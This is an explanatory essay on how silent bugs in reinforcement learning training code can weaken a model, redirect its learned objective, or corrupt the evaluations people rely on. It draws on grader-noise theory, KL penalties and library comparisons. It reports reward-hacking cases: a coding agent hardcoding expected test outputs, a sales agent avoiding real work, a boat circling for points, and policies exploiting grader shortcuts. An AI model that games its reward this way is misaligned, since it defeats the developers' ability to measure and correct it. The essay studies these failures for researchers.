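# Do Undetected Bugs in Reinforcement Learning Training Threaten Alignment, or Only Performance?

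## What counts as a bug in reinforcement learning training, and how it can stay hidden

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that scored well become more likely. Researchers have long used it to train programs that play games or steer robots. Companies now also use it in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

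The code that runs reinforcement learning training contains mistakes, as large programs generally do. Some mistakes stop the run, but others let it finish and produce a system that seems to work and may even score well. People who build and study these systems disagree about how much such undetected mistakes matter. They may only make the system weaker than it could have been, or they may also change what it learns to pursue or distort the measurements people use to decide whether to trust it.

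### The training loop

A program learning to race a boat in a video game shows how reinforcement learning works. The environment, here the game, supplies an observation, which may be the picture on the screen or a list of numbers such as position and speed. The policy, which is the model being trained, maps that observation to an action, such as turning left. The game advances one step, and a piece of code called the grader scores what happened. This score is the reward. The cycle repeats until the race ends. One race is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The trainer takes a batch of episodes and changes the policy's internal numbers so that actions that led to a higher return than expected become more likely, and the rest less likely. The updated policy then races again, still learning only from its scores and without being shown the right move.

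A language model goes through the same loop. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from simple grid puzzles to reasoning models, describes them all in terms of observations, actions, rewards and policies. For a language model, the observation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the episode is a whole answer, sometimes including calls to a search engine or other tool.

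Training setups differ most in the grader. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned judge. People rate or compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then does the scoring, because people could not read millions of answers. When a task has a checkable result, a program can score the output instead, by running a unit test on the model's code or comparing its final answer with the known one.

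Training also needs limits on how much the model changes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, limits how far each update moves the policy, so that one unlucky batch cannot undo what the model learned from earlier ones. Language-model training often adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage began. Without that penalty, a model trained to maximize reward can end up producing nonsense that scores well.

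Each of these parts is code, and each feeds the next. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure in generating answers, computing rewards, applying the constrained update, estimating expected return or interacting with outside tools can distort training or "even silently invalidate the optimization objective". Verma's list of pitfalls includes small errors that need not stop a run, such as recording a missing reward as zero, counting padding tokens toward the update, or training the model on text that a tool wrote.

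### Silent bugs

A bug is a place where the training code does something its developers did not intend. A silent bug raises no error or warning, so the run appears normal.

An early count of silent bugs comes from ordinary deep learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular programming interface to Google's TensorFlow library. Three reviewers read the reports independently. They kept a report only if the library's developers had accepted it as a real bug, someone could reproduce it, the program had neither crashed nor hung, and a fix existed. Seventy-seven reports, about one in fifteen, met all four conditions. The sample could not include bugs that no user ever suspected, so this fraction does not measure the rate of silent bugs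 in software.

In one of the 77 cases, a user trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it immediately and measured 50%, which is no better than guessing on that data. No error or warning appeared. The user could tell something was wrong only because a saved model should score the same after reloading. Tambon and colleagues add that people who get an odd result tend to suspect their own code before they suspect the library it uses.

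### Why reinforcement learning hides them well

The Keras user could check the result against a known right answer, but reinforcement learning seldom offers one. Nobody knows in advance what return a correct program would reach on a new task, so a poor score may mean a bug, a hard task or too little training, and a good score does not rule out a bug. Some toy problems are an exception because their best possible return is known. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises trying an algorithm on these first, but says only that this will expose "extreme bugs".

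*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test, which software engineers call an oracle, could catch every silent bug in these libraries, since the correct output depends on what the caller was trying to do. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) try to build an oracle for reinforcement learning from the mathematics of stable control systems, because they consider hidden bugs more threatening than obvious ones.

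Random variation between runs makes bugs harder to spot. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the policy's starting weights and its random choices while exploring, and the same code can do well on one seed and badly on another. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide for newcomers that OpenAI hosts, recommends at least three seeds and preferably ten or more. Even then, Achiam warns, two groups of seeds can give learning curves so different that they seem to come from different experiments. A bug that reduces the return by a tenth can go unnoticed amid that variation. Testing a suspected cause is also slow. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes guessing at a cause, starting a run, finding it still broken the next morning, and having made no progress after a week.

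Bugs in reinforcement learning can also stay hidden because the policy adapts to them. A policy with a wrong input or a wrong reward keeps changing until it does as well as it can with the fault in place, whereas a payroll program with a wrong formula prints wrong totals until somebody fixes it. Winter (2021), in *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, trained a policy to steer a game unit that gathered resources and built more units. The policy worked very well until it started building, when its movement became completely random. The code had been shuffling the units' positions at every time step, which presumably did no harm while there was only one unit. The random movement was a clue to that bug, but Winter took more than a month to find another, a single input number on the wrong scale.

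A fault in the grader is harder to spot from the usual charts, because the policy learns to satisfy the faulty grader and the reward curve climbs as it would in a healthy run. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Only a measurement that does not use the same grader can reveal such a gap between reward and accuracy.

### Bugs and badly chosen rewards

Reward can rise while results get worse even if the code has no bugs. The code may do exactly what its developers intended, but the reward they chose may be a poor measure of what they want. This is called misspecification, and the standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

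OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Anyone who saw only the benchmark score would have thought the agent raced very well, because the failure was visible only in how the boat moved.

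That code needed no correction, because the game counted targets as its designers intended and the researchers used its score as they intended. A useful test for a bug is whether the problem would go away if the code matched its authors' intention exactly. The boat would still circle the lagoon, so the problem was in what people intended.

The test gives clear answers for a boat but less clear ones for the simulated offices and software tools in which companies now train language-model agents. In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W draws on experience of reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini models and groups bugs and badly chosen rewards together as harness failures. In one example, which is a bug by any definition, a mock customer database returns records that are minutes out of date whenever it is under load. A sales agent acts sensibly on an old record, receives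 a penalty, and learns to send harmless follow-up emails and avoid the real sales work. In the next example, a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, and the coding agent learns to write the expected outputs into the program. Here a badly chosen reward leads to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward without accomplishing the task.

Other items on Auriel W's list might be either mistakes or deliberate choices, such as a grader that rounds its scores so that a superb action and a mediocre one both earn 1.0. When one firm builds an environment and another trains a model in it, there are two firms' intentions to compare the code with.

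A given reward has the same effect on the policy whether it comes from a typing error or from deliberate design. Experiments on badly chosen rewards are therefore evidence about bugs, but weaker evidence, because the two kinds of mistake tend to differ. Someone who designs a reward tries to make it resemble the goal and usually comes close, while a typo can reward something absurd. An absurd reward may be worse for the system, but it is probably easier to notice.

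### Four possible results

A silent bug can lead to any of four results. The examples in the table are invented.

| Result | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing that anyone can measure | The code shuffles the list of practice races twice where once would do. |
| Capability loss | The system does the intended task worse, and pursues nothing else | The boat's speed reaches the policy one step late, so it clips buoys on sharp turns. |
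| Objective shift | The system competently pursues something other than the intended task | A swapped column pays a delivery robot for kilometres driven instead of parcels delivered, and it becomes a superb long-distance driver. |
| Oversight damage | The evidence for judging the model becomes less trustworthy, whether or not its behaviour changes | A test script loads last month's copy of the model, so the safety report describes a system nobody will release. |

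An objective shift differs from a capability loss in that the system still pursues something competently. Winter's unit wandered at random and pursued nothing, whereas the delivery robot does have something it pursues and would keep driving in a city it had never seen. That persistence in new situations is the sign of a learned objective, meaning what a trained system's behaviour competently pursues, including in situations unlike its training. Auriel W's sales agent is harder to classify. It has learned to avoid its job consistently, and whether that amounts to an objective depends on how far the habit extends to new situations.

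A finding that a bug has no effect is provisional. Achiam notes that a program can work in one environment despite a bug serious enough to break it in others, so he advises testing in more than one. A single bug can also have more than one effect. If the same faulty grader scores both the training runs and the final evaluation, the bug shifts the objective and also hides the shift.

### Two views of the danger

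On one view, a broken system mostly fails to work, and people notice. Achiam writes that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", by which he means that the program runs without errors but the agent never learns the task, which shows in its score. The forum thread *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is about whether a reversed sign in an AI's objective could cause something worse than extinction. One commenter there expects that a system trained from scratch on the negative of its intended goal would in all likelihood just fail to learn, "as has happened the many times I've done this myself".

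The opposite view is that training compensates for mistakes, so the harmful ones go unnoticed. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, says that a misconfigured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse", and people rarely look for a bug in a system that works. Auriel W adds that the damage can go beyond slightly worse performance, because broken environments teach models the wrong things.

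Both camps accept that neural networks tolerate errors, but they disagree about what this implies. In the thread *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, the commenter 1a3orn finds it reassuring, since a method that "still works just fine" with pieces missing will not become misaligned through a single mistake. But the same tolerance can hide bugs, because training that works fine gives no sign that anything is missing. Practitioners' experience can't settle the question alone, because it covers only the bugs they found, and they mostly looked for bugs when the score was bad. The forum commenter's confidence also applied only to a system that starts with no knowledge. A language model can already write and plan when reinforcement learning begins, so it has far less to learn from a faulty reward before it can do the wrong thing well.

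## What theory says: which faults weaken learning and which redirect it

Part of this disagreement has a mathematical answer. For any reward, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, though several may tie. A fault in the training code that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make training slow, noisy or incomplete, which is a capability loss. If a fault changes the best policy, successful training leads to the wrong behaviour, and a stronger training algorithm learns that behaviour sooner.

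### The update rule and where faults enter it

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of the policy gradient, a rule for changing the policy after each batch of scored answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose core update is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

Here x is a prompt, and the yᵢ are the G answers that the policy samples for it. θ is the policy's parameters, Δθ is the change to them in one update, and η is the step size. πθ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer yᵢ, and ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move θ to make that answer more likely. Aᵢ is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update therefore makes answers more likely if their reward is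 above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In a game, x is the observation at one moment, y is the action, and the advantage compares the return that followed with an estimate of the usual return from that point.

A fault can enter at any of these symbols. If x is wrong or incomplete, the reward still ranks outcomes correctly, so the best policy is the one that does the intended task best with poor information. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent can wait for no points, or jump once for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot observe the time remaining does best by never jumping, which is purely a loss of capability. An observation that contains extra information is more dangerous, because a policy that sees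 the answer key in its prompt learns to copy it.

Training can compensate for faults in how actions are carried out. If the code swaps left and right before a command reaches a robot's motors, the policy learns to send the opposite command, and the robot turns the wrong way if someone fixes the swap before deployment. If the code credits a reward to an answer that did not earn it, the update pushes the policy in a meaningless direction.

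Computing the advantage removes some reward errors. Adding the same number to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, because the group's average rises by the same amount. If every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. However, an advantage estimate that leaves out some future reward can change the best policy even when the reward code is correct, as happens with time limits. In the optimizer, a wrong step size makes learning slow or unstable, and a wrong sign has the same effect as reversing every reward.

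### Reward errors that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number cannot change which policy is best, since it multiplies every return equally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a much less obvious change is also safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. The code may then add to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ the amount

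F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 by which the return shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Over an episode, nearly all of these additions cancel. Each potential enters once when the agent arrives in a situation and leaves again when it departs, and what remains is a term for the last situation minus Φ of the first. The policy does not choose where it starts. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing, and in one that does end, setting the potential to zero at every ending removes it. So every policy's return changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment.

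Programmers use such additions, known as reward shaping, to guide an agent toward its goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites the standard cautionary example from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for progress toward its goal and learned to ride in circles collecting the bonus. A small coding error is enough to cause similar behavior. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step toward a door and loses 1 for each step away, with almost no discounting. Walking back and forth earns nothing. If the code clips negative rewards to zero, each round trip earns 1 point, and in a long enough episode the robot earns more by pacing than by leaving.

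A reward can also vary without harm, as long as its average for each action stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this in its catalogue of reward changes. A reward of 2 points for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin toss has the same expected value as 1 point every time, so noise that doesn't depend on behaviour doesn't change the best policy. By the same rule, an event that cannot happen in the environment can have any reward. A wrong reward for such an event can stay in the code for years and then matter when somebody reuses the reward in a simulator where the event is possible.

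These results concern the best policy, and Bahrpeyma points out that they do not determine how learning goes in a finite run. For instance, rewards a thousand times too large may wreck a run with a fixed step size, although GRPO cancels the error by dividing by the standard deviation.

### Random mistakes by the grader

Many graders for language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a bug flips this verdict at random with probability p. An answer whose true reward is r keeps it with probability 1 − p and gets 1 − r otherwise, so its expected reward is

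(1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r

Subtracting the group average removes the first p, which is the same for right and wrong answers. The useful signal is the gap between them, 1 − 2p.

| Chance of a flip (p) | Expected reward, right answer | Expected reward, wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

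Right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones when four in ten verdicts are wrong, but they earn less when six in ten are.

A grader may accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, gives the general gap as 1 minus the sum of these two rates, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a J of 0.05, so it still teaches the right thing, but very slowly.

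Rad and colleagues analyzed GRPO under this kind of noise in a simplified model where each answer is either good or bad. The share of bad answers shrinks if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. When half the answers are good, learning runs at 80% of its noise-free speed with p = 0.1 and at 20% with p = 0.4. The gap widens later in training, when ten times as much training cuts the share of bad answers about a hundredfold under a perfect grader but only about tenfold if the grader sometimes rejects good answers. With unlimited training, both runs would still reach the same result. Real runs have limited budgets, so Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. In experiments on real models, some policies also tolerated far less noise than J predicts.

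On many tasks, a J below zero would produce a run that looks broken rather than a system with a reversed goal. A reversed arithmetic grader rewards every answer except the correct one, so a model can earn reward by writing nonsense. This fits the experience of the forum commenter whose accidental sign flips had produced systems that failed to learn. Reversal is more worrying when the original reward marks something specific and harmful as the worst outcome, because the reversed reward then favors that outcome.

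### Mistakes the policy can find

The flip calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes don't depend on what the policy does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer's content. For example, a grader makes a systematic error if it always accepts answers containing a certain keyword. Random error rates stay constant during training, but a policy can change the rate of systematic errors by learning to trigger or avoid them.

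Suppose a coding grader is correct except that it always accepts wrong programs that use one particular shortcut. The untrained policy uses the shortcut in 1% of its answers, so an audit finds the grader right 99% of the time. If the policy can honestly solve at most 30% of the tasks, honest work earns an average reward of at most 0.3, while the shortcut earns 1. The best policy under this grader uses the shortcut on every task it cannot solve and gains no reward by avoiding it on the others. Once the policy has learned this, the same grader is right at most 30% of the time. If the grader instead made errors at random on 1% of answers, right answers would still earn 0.98 more on average than wrong ones, and the errors would do almost no harm.

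The effect of a systematic fault depends on the shortcut it rewards. If the shortcut is easy and compatible with good work, nearly every answer soon earns a reward of 1, so the advantages vanish and improvement stalls. If the shortcut interferes with the task, training can remove skills the policy had. Egashira and colleagues found that complete collapse is possible even when the grader wrongly accepts very few answers at the start.

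Errors tied to particular tasks have a different effect again, since the policy can't choose its tasks. If an answer key is wrong for one task in ten, the policy can learn the other nine at full speed while learning the key's mistake on the tenth. Random flips at a rate of 10% would slow learning on all ten tasks and teach no particular wrong answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports such unevenness in deployed test suites for code. The undeserved reward did not compound on average, but close to half of it went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict from the code.

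In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) built a general theory of reward errors. Their model has a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed reward, and its effect varies with the situation. The model covers software bugs, badly chosen rewards and broken sensors. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower causes a buffer overflow that gives it the maximum reward.

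One theorem shows that without some assumption about how rewards are corrupted, no learning method can do well in every case. For any world, one can construct another in which good and bad are swapped, but the corruption also differs, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. An agent that earns much true reward in one of these worlds must therefore earn little in the other. A second, more discouraging theorem shows that even if few situations have corrupt rewards and good situations are plentiful, an agent that treats the observed reward merely as evidence about the true one can do almost as badly as possible, because it can't tell which rewards to distrust.

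Everitt and colleagues illustrated the problem in a small grid world. Four good tiles gave a reward of 0.9 per step, ordinary tiles gave 0.1, and a corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 while its true reward was 0. After a million steps, a standard learning agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. Another agent, which picked at random among tiles whose observed reward met a threshold, averaged about the same observed reward but between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, depending on the threshold.

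Their remedy is to check rewards against more than one source of information. If at most q sources are corrupt and more than 2q sources cover the same situation, a majority vote recovers the true reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one source, the reward the agent receives in that situation. The theorem is a good reason to score a sample of outputs with a second, independent grader, though two graders that share a bug count as one source.

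### Faults in how the code counts time

Some of the mistakes that are hardest to notice involve time. Suppose a delivery robot should earn 10 points for a delivery and lose 0.1 per step. The customer is at least 20 steps away, and the episode ends at delivery or after 200 steps. The best return is 8, for going straight there. If someone omits the penalty's minus sign, going straight there earns 12 but arriving on step 200 earns 30, so the best policy is to delay the delivery until the last step. If every episode lasted exactly 200 steps whatever the robot did, the same typo would add 40 to every return and leave the best policy unchanged.

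Adding this constant c at every step is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every situation. It can do harm only because that potential is not zero where the episode ends. In language models, a constant added once per answer cancels within the group, but one added for every word rewards longer or shorter answers, depending on its sign.

A wrong discount factor (γ) can also redirect a policy. Suppose an agent must choose between a goal worth 20 points two steps away and one worth 50 points twenty steps away. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values at the start are 19.6 and 40.9, so the agent should choose the farther goal. If γ is mistyped as 0.9, the values are 16.2 and 6.1, and the agent should choose the nearer one. It would do so efficiently, and nothing in its behaviour would suggest a fault.

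Pardo and colleagues show the same kind of change when the reward and discount factor are both correct. Training code often cuts episodes short so that the agent sees more varied situations, even when the real task has no deadline. At the cut, the code should add an estimate of the reward still to come. They say a common mistake is to treat the cut as a real ending, after which the agent can earn nothing more.

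One test of this used a grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and episodes stopped after three steps. The agent whose code treated this cutoff as a true ending always headed for the closest goal, even without enough time to reach it. The agent whose code included the estimated value of continuing past the cutoff learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere in the grid. Both agents had the same reward function, so even a careful review of the reward code would have missed the fault, which was in the value estimate used to compute the advantage.

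In a simulated hopping task, an agent that could see the clock learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This was the best policy for a timed task, but a poor one for a robot that should keep hopping. Another agent, which could not see the clock and did not discount future rewards, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling over.

### What a sign error does under a KL penalty

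Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward changes the best policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces output y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, written KL(π‖ref). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define a new policy

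π*(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/ref(y)] + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective makes ref cancel, and what remains is

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which makes π* the best policy. π* is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. Skalse and colleagues give a formula of the same exponential form for training that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied.

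The table shows how sign errors affect an invented model with four possible outputs and a penalty strength of 0.5. The columns for correct signs and for a flipped reward give the best policy's probability of each output. With both signs flipped, the best policy always gives a single output, so the last column shows what each output would score if the model always gave it.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Correct signs | Reward flipped | Score with both flipped |
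|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.061 | −0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.444 | 0.4 |
| Obscene | 0.01 | −2 | 0.00004 | 0.495 | 4.3 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹² | 13.8 |

With correct signs, the model praises about 88% of the time and almost never writes obscene text. If a bug flips only the reward's sign, obscene text rises from 1% in the reference model to about 49%. Gibberish stays negligible because the penalty still works, so the model fluently writes what its developers most wanted to avoid. The bug changes the model's objective with little loss of ability. A weaker penalty raises the share of obscene text further, and at β = 0.1 nearly every output would be obscene.

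If the bug also flips the penalty, the objective becomes β·KL(π‖π*) minus a constant, so training rewards the policy for its distance from π*, the policy that correct code would have produced. An output's score is the negative of its reward plus β·log(1/ref(y)), and the second term favors improbable text. Obscene text scores 2 + 2.3 = 4.3, and gibberish scores 0 + 13.8 = 13.8. The optimal policy therefore writes only gibberish, which anyone who reads a sample will notice.

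The penalty also makes some otherwise harmless errors matter. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, which lets the policy drift much further from its reference. Random flips keep the policy closer to the reference, because they multiply the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers by 1 − 2p. If a right and a wrong answer are equally likely in the reference model and β is again 0.5, the best policy gives the right one 88% of the time under a perfect grader, but only 60% of the time if the grader flips four verdicts in ten. More training with that grader can't raise this figure, because 60% is the optimum.

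### The best policy and the learned policy

Training does not always reach the best policy. It can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples, and in Rad and colleagues' model an answer that starts with zero probability stays there. The gibberish in the table has a reference probability of one in a trillion. A run that sampled a billion outputs at that rate would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing it, so with both signs flipped, the best output the run was likely to find would be the obscene one. But real gibberish takes many forms, and a model might drift into it one odd word at a time. The formula alone does not determine which of these would happen, though OpenAI's 2019 sign error produced fluent obscene text.

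The same limit applies to holes in a grader. The policy gets no reward from a shortcut it never tries, so the hole does no harm until a longer run or a more capable model leads to its discovery. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to get better at exploiting corrupt rewards as they get better at earning rewards in general. A bug that was harmless in one training run may therefore do harm in a later one.

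A policy can earn the highest possible return and still have learned something other than what its developers think. In the two-goal grid, the 50-point goal is always in the top-right corner, so heading for the goal and heading for the corner are the same behaviour, and no reward from that grid can favour one over the other. If somebody moves the goal, a neural network trained there might follow it or might go to the empty corner, depending on how the network generalizes. Correct reward code does not guarantee that the network will behave as intended, just as faulty code does not guarantee that it will behave harmfully.

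## Studies that compare or repair implementations

Nobody knows where the faults in a real program are, so researchers run several programs meant to implement the same algorithm, with the same settings on the same task. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the programs are not doing the same thing. This method, which software engineers call differential testing, doesn't show which program is right, so researchers also change one detail at a time, often by repairing a suspected fault, and check whether the scores change.

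### Early comparisons on simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues first measured the variation between random seeds that Achiam warns about. They trained ten agents with the same code on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and split the runs into two sets of five. The two average learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016).

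They then compared three programs for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm from which PPO developed. On HalfCheetah, with the same network and settings, the original code averaged 1,939 points, the rllab library 834, and OpenAI's Baselines library 205. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the Baselines code scored 2,828, slightly above the original's 2,674, so a test on Hopper alone would have given no reason to suspect it. Not every difference between the programs was a mistake, since they also used different optimizers for one component.

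*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examines why PPO beats TRPO. PPO is best known for a clipping rule that limits each update, but OpenAI's PPO code also contained nine additions that the published description barely mentioned or left out. The researchers removed these from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO. The table shows returns on three simulated robots, with each figure averaged over at least 80 agents.

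| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The additions raised returns by 9% to 76% and generally mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The table also shows that PPO without any of the additions still earned over four-fifths of its full score, so a programmer who had left them out by accident could easily have mistaken the result for a success. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding a bug in their own first implementation of both algorithms.

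One of the nine additions is value-loss clipping. PPO computes advantages with the help of a second network, which predicts the return from each situation. The obvious way to train this network is to minimize the squared error (V − target)², where V is its prediction. OpenAI's code minimizes this instead:

max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²]

V_old is the prediction before the current round of updates, and the clip function keeps V within ε of V_old. Suppose V_old is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once V passes 10.2, the second term stays at (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24 and the first falls below it. The maximum then no longer depends on V, so the loss stops moving V toward 12 until the next round.

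Whether the clipping helps depends on the size of the rewards. If returns run into the thousands, predictions that can move only about 0.2 per round will take a very long time to catch up. Another of the nine additions divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running sum, which keeps returns small enough for the limit to make sense. If a programmer copies the clipping without the scaling, the program will run without errors but probably learn slowly.

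*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2022) includes advantage normalization, which subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. The result depends on which actions the code averages over. Suppose six actions have advantages from 1 to 6, and the code processes them in two halves, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. The action with advantage 3 becomes less likely if the code subtracts the average of all six, 3.5, but more likely if it subtracts the average of its half, 2. The code assigns actions to halves at random, so over many batches the difference mostly adds noise.

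PPO has many more choices of this kind. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on them in five simulated robot tasks. The results depended surprisingly heavily on the distribution of actions that an agent starts training with.

### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

The largest direct comparison is by Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They found 23 papers that had treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. They took PPO implementations from five popular libraries, applied the settings from the original PPO paper, and trained five agents per implementation on each of 56 Atari games. The training took about 10,000 GPU hours. They counted a run as superhuman if the agent's average score over its last 100 episodes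 beat a professional human tester's score.

Agents from three libraries (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines) were superhuman in 50% of runs, compared with less than 15% for RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their own repository, so the fault was partly in how people were told to use the library. Tianshou's agents could still master simple games such as Pong, so a user who began with Pong would have seen nothing wrong. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the study appeared.

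The three good libraries performed about equally overall, but their scores differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the source code and found three differences that might explain this. Two concerned gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the network. The libraries limited the size of gradients differently, and only Baselines averaged them over several processes. They switched off each of these features, but the score gaps remained.

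The third difference was the maximum length of a game. Baselines relied on the default of an older game library, which allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the others stopped at exactly 108,000. Setting the same limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. In Atlantis, the Baselines average fell from 2.09 million points to 0.85 million, close to the other two libraries' 0.88 and 0.95 million. In Double Dunk it rose from −13.4 to −3.0, and in Tennis from −14.2 to −3.9.

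In Atlantis, the program with the odd setting looked more than twice as good as the other programs. A longer game gives an agent more time to learn, but it also lets an agent of unchanged skill collect or lose more points. The published averages don't show how much each effect contributed to the gap. If much of it came from the extra time to score, the setting mainly changed what the score measured, which would be a small case of oversight damage.

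After Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining differences, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more, in value clipping and timeout handling, which could account for the other six games. Timeouts matter because Pardo and colleagues showed in a small grid that mishandling a cutoff can make an agent prefer the wrong goal. Nobody knows whether anything similar happened in the Atari games, because the study recorded only points.

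Finally, Hundal and colleagues repeated a 2017 study with over 300 citations, which had recommended settings for another algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They used a different library's DDPG and tested three of the recommendations:

| Setting | Original finding | With a different library |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | The largest network is best | It ties with a medium-sized one |
| Reward scale | Leaving rewards unscaled is best | All three scales tie |
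| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Two of the three conclusions therefore changed, both from a clear winner to a tie. A tie is a milder result than a reversal, but researchers following the advice might still see no benefit from it. These results come from one replication on a single robot.

### Two engines for one language model

A language-model training run usually contains two implementations of the same model. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the answers. A separate training engine then calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was and computes the update. Both engines load the same weights and should give every token the same probability. But they add numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they calculate, the totals can differ slightly.

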